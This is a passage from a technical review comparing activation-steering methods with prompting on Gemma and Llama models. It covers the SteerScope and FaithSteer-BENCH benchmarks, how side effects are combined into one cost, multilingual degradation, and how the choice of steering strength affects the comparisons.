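On AxBench's layer-20 concepts, A-PSR scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.075 for prompting. A-PSR scored higher because it expressed the concept more strongly. On the smaller model, its answers were also noticeably less relevant, but the stronger concept expression outweighed this in the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean doesn't measure what else A-PSR might have changed.

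### SteerScope

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, SteerScope (October 2026), covers far more side effects. It compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma models: 19 that change hidden states, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. Of its 15 metrics, one measures the target effect (again as concept expression from 0 to 2), eleven measure side effects, and three measure how well a method works in other languages, with fewer training examples, and with different samples of examples.

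Yang and colleagues tested most steering methods at 14 strengths and drew a trade-off curve for each, with the gain in concept expression on one axis and a combined measure of side effects on the other. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength setting, so each appears as a single point.

The main comparison is with the tailored prompt, an instruction that a language model writes for each concept. On both Gemma models, no steering method had a larger target effect than this prompt without also having larger combined side effects. A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.30 points on Gemma-2-9B, with side effects of 0.12, and by 1.20 points on Gemma-2-2B, with side effects of 0.11.

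A-PSR has a larger target effect than the prompt but also does more damage. An operator who needs the concept to be unmistakable might accept the extra damage.

### Eleven measures in one number

Two of the eleven side-effect metrics are the judge's scores for relevance and fluency. Five are scores on the benchmarks MMLU, TruthfulQA, MATH, IFEval and SuperGLUE (a collection of eight language-understanding tasks). Two come from BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. One of these measures bias when the question gives enough information to answer, and the other measures bias when it doesn't. The last two are the share of harmful requests the model complies with and the share of harmless requests it refuses.

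For each metric, Yang and colleagues calculate how much worse the steered model is than the unsteered one, then divide by the metric's full range, which is 2 for the judge's scores and 1 for the rest. The combined cost is the plain average:

cost = (1/11) Σ (loss on metric j) / (range of metric j)

A cost of 0.12 means an average loss of 12% of the range across the eleven metrics. The model could have lost 0.12 on every metric, or 0.66 on two and nothing on the other nine. Gains on some metrics also offset losses on others, unlike in the entanglement score from Siu and colleagues. For example, a model that wrote only gibberish would lose heavily on relevance and fluency but probably score better on the last two metrics, because gibberish neither helps with a harmful request nor refuses a harmless one.

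Weighting the eleven components equally still involves choices about what matters. Bias has two components and maths has one, while the eight SuperGLUE tasks share one. A component's range also affects its influence on the total. TruthfulQA has two options per question here, so a model that scores 70% can fall only about 20 points before it reaches chance. Fluency can fall by its whole range, so it has more influence.

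The next table uses invented losses on two metrics to show how such choices can reverse a ranking. The unsteered model has perfect fluency and gets 40% of the maths problems right.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency loss | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Maths loss | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Cost with equal weights | 0.125 | 0.150 |
| Cost with maths counted twice | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| Cost with losses as a share of the unsteered score | 0.275 | 0.225 |

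Method A has the lower cost with equal weights, and method B has the lower cost in the last two rows.

### The reweighting test

Yang and colleagues tested whether their conclusion depended on equal weights by drawing a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. For each set, they recalculated every cost and checked whether any other method, at any strength, had both a higher target effect and a lower cost than the tailored prompt.

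| Random weights | No method better on both, 2B | No method better on both, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| Any mix equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Mostly on a few metrics | 88.6% | 92.1% |

The conclusion therefore holds up for anyone who cares about most of the metrics. When a few metrics carry most of the weight, another method beats the prompt on both counts in roughly one case in ten. Dividing a metric by a different constant is equivalent to changing its weight, so the test also covers many other ways of normalising. It can't cover side effects that none of the eleven metrics detects.

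The test concerns only the prompt's position and gives little information about the order of the steering methods. That order changed from metric to metric, more so on Gemma-2-2B than on Gemma-2-9B. In particular, a method's rank on refusals of harmless requests had a weak or negative correlation with its rank on most other metrics. Anyone choosing a steering method for a particular job should look at the separate metrics.

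### Gains at low strength

Weak steering sometimes raised scores on unrelated tests. Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors on MMLU with Gemma-2-2B, which removed the gains or turned them into losses. They interpret this as a sign that the added concept interacts with the ability being tested.

The reversal alone is weak evidence for such a link. Suppose, as an invented example, that steering at strength α changes accuracy by 2α − 4α² points. Accuracy rises by 0.25 points at α = 0.25 and falls by 2 points at α = 1. Steering with the reversed vector at α = 0.25 lowers accuracy by 0.75 points. Any vector whose effect on accuracy has a linear part will, at small strengths, help slightly in one direction and harm in the other, whatever the vector represents.

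SteerScope's main MMLU test averages over 500 concepts, so accidental gains and losses from their separate vectors should largely cancel. A gain that remains after averaging suggests that vectors from the same method have something in common. For example, they might all push the model away from an answer letter that it chooses too often. Counting how often the model chooses each letter before and after steering would test this.

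### Prompts in other languages

Yang and colleagues also gave the models the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They ran each method at the strength that had given it the best overall score in English. The table shows results on Gemma-2-9B, relative to the unsteered model in the same language. The first number in each cell is for English and the second is the average for the other four languages.

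| | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 1.08, 1.08 | 0.04, 0.08 | 0.04, 0.03 |
| Fixed template | 1.45, 1.46 | 0.51, 0.70 | −0.03, −0.12 |
| A-PSR | 1.41, 1.42 | 0.20, 0.27 | 0.10, 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25, 1.32 | 0.44, 0.82 | 0.09, 0.20 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24, 1.24 | 0.91, 1.27 | 0.22, 0.32 |
| Difference of means | 0.46, 0.54 | 0.38, 0.67 | 0.14, 0.20 |

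The target effect carried over almost completely to other languages, but relevance fell more than in English. HyperSteer's loss of relevance nearly doubled. On Gemma-2-2B, 11 of the 13 methods with a clear overall gain in English lost more relevance in the other languages, and nine lost more fluency. Those 13 include prompting and fine-tuning, so the problem isn't limited to steering. A team that tests a vector only in English could still badly underestimate its side effects for users of other languages.

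### FaithSteer-BENCH and the single setting

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, took the opposite approach to SteerScope by fixing one strength for each method and model. They used calibration data to choose the strength with the largest target effect across several behaviours. Each method then had to pass three tests: a large enough target effect, an average accuracy loss of no more than 2 points on four benchmarks, and a target effect that survived changes to the prompt.

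For refusal, they reported all three tests for two kinds of vector on four models. None of the eight combinations passed the first test, which required a probability of at least 0.70 for the intended answer and a rise of at least 0.15, among other conditions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, difference-of-means steering raised the probability from 0.65 to 0.77, which was too small a rise. On Gemma-7B, it raised the probability from 0.42 to 0.58, which was a large enough rise but too low a final value. Whether a vector passes fixed limits like these depends heavily on the unsteered model's probability.

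The accuracy test gave a more useful result, partly because two methods happened to have the same target effect, which allows a fair comparison at a single setting. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, difference-of-means steering and a vector from a trained classifier both brought the probability of the intended answer to 0.77. Average accuracy rose by 1.5 points with difference-of-means steering and fell by 11.3 points with the classifier vector.

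By contrast, a vector from the main axis of variation in the hidden states, applied at its chosen strength of 20, lowered the probability of the intended refusal answer on the same model from 0.65 to 0.60 and cut MMLU accuracy from 65% to 49%. A lower strength might have worked. Steering in the opposite direction might have worked too, because the sign of this kind of axis is arbitrary and the search covered only strengths from −2 to 24. With results at only one strength, we can't tell whether the method or the choice of strength was the problem.

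The third test compared the target effect under normal and altered prompts. The hardest alteration encoded the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The probability of the intended answer then fell to about 0.5 in every case, which is what a model would get by guessing between two options. These models may have been unable to decode the question.

Only difference-of-means steering on Gemma-7B passed. The probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, keeping 83% of its original value, above the required 80%. With the same method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, it fell from 0.77 to 0.51, keeping only 66%. The method looked more robust on Gemma-7B because the probability there started lower and had less room to fall.

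The hallucination results need more caution. In every row for Llama-2-7B-Chat, Ding and colleagues report the same figures for hallucination as for corrigibility, which suggests a copying error.

### When a curve is necessary

Testing one setting is enough when an operator has already decided to use it and wants to know what it does. It also makes sense for tests that take a lot of work, such as human ratings or prompts in many languages, once a simpler sweep has found a promising strength. Raj used both approaches, sweeping nine coefficients, including zero, and then fixing the choice before any further tests. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that testing a single setting, as they did, doesn't show the trade-off across strengths.

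Comparing methods usually requires a curve, because the result can depend on how much damage is acceptable. Heyman and Vandeputte steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas and adjusted each method until its answers reached a set level of coherence. The table gives the average trait score at a coherence of 80 out of 100 and at the stricter level that prompted answers reached.

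| | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at the prompt's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 49.8 | 30.2 |
| S-PSR | 98.8 | 74.7 |
| A-PSR | 99.2 | 96.4 |
| Prompting | not applicable | 95.7 |

At a coherence of 80, steering one layer with S-PSR looks as good as steering all of them with A-PSR. At the stricter level, A-PSR is more than 20 points ahead. Repeating a comparison under several limits on side effects helps show whether the result depends on the limit chosen. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* varied its KL budget in this way, and its main result held from a quarter of the budget to four times that amount.

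The curves also need a common axis. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares methods that have different strength settings by matching the angle by which they rotate the hidden state. However, two methods can have very different target effects at the same angle. Plotting side effects against the target effect, as Yang and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

### The case for steering

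A strength setting lets an operator raise or lower a vector's effect in small steps without rewriting anything, and reach target effects stronger than the tailored prompt's. An operator can also word a prompt to request more or less of an effect, but SteerScope tested each kind of prompt at only one setting, so the prompts' trade-off curves are unknown. Prompts can produce very strong target effects too. On Gemma-2-9B, the fixed template slightly exceeded A-PSR in concept expression, though it lost more than twice as much relevance.

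Steering does better than prompting on some measures. Heyman and Vandeputte found that A-PSR had a higher average trait score than prompting at the same coherence on all three models they tested, by about one point on two Llama models and 12 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Yang and colleagues also found that some steering methods did better than the tailored prompt on certain capability metrics.

Steering can supplement a prompt as well as replace it. When Heyman and Vandeputte asked Mistral-7B-Instruct for answers in a particular format, it complied 61.8% of the time. Combining the same prompt with S-PSR steering raised compliance to 85.5%, while coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

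Steering may also be harder for a user to override than an instruction. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) found that interventions trained to suppress concepts in Gemma-3 models withstood attacks in the user's prompt that defeated instructions to avoid the concept. SteerScope's harmful-request test doesn't measure this, because it doesn't include attempts by a user to talk the model out of the target behaviour.

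### One layer and two older models

SteerScope's single-layer methods all act at layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through Gemma-2-2B but 48% of the way through Gemma-2-9B. AxBench's results suggest that layer 20 was a poor choice for some of these methods on the smaller model. Difference-of-means steering scored 0.30 at layer 10 and 0.18 at layer 20, and ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 and 0.51. The two layers were tested on different concepts, but prompting scored about the same on both sets, so the concepts probably don't explain the drop. A-PSR acts at every layer, so part of its lead over the other steering methods may come from where it acts.

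Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. In AxBench, prompting improved much more than most steering methods between the 2B and 9B models, and A-PSR's lead over prompting shrank from 0.14 to 0.05. Prompting might overtake A-PSR on newer models that follow instructions better, but two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

The amount of training data matters too. In SteerScope's English test on Gemma-2-9B, with 144 labelled examples per concept, A-PSR had an overall gain of 1.18 and the tailored prompt had 1.03. In a separate test with 24 examples, A-PSR gained 0.91 and the prompt 1.06.

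Some of the tests probably understate the damage from every method. Five of the eleven side-effect metrics compare the scores of fixed answer options, which can hide a loss of confidence, and the MATH problems all come from the easiest difficulty level.

Yang and colleagues used the full English evaluation set to choose each method's strength for the language and training-data tests. Most steering methods had 14 settings to choose from and the prompts had one, which favours steering. The advantage is probably small, because each average covers about 5,000 answers, and it doesn't affect the full trade-off curves, which show every strength.
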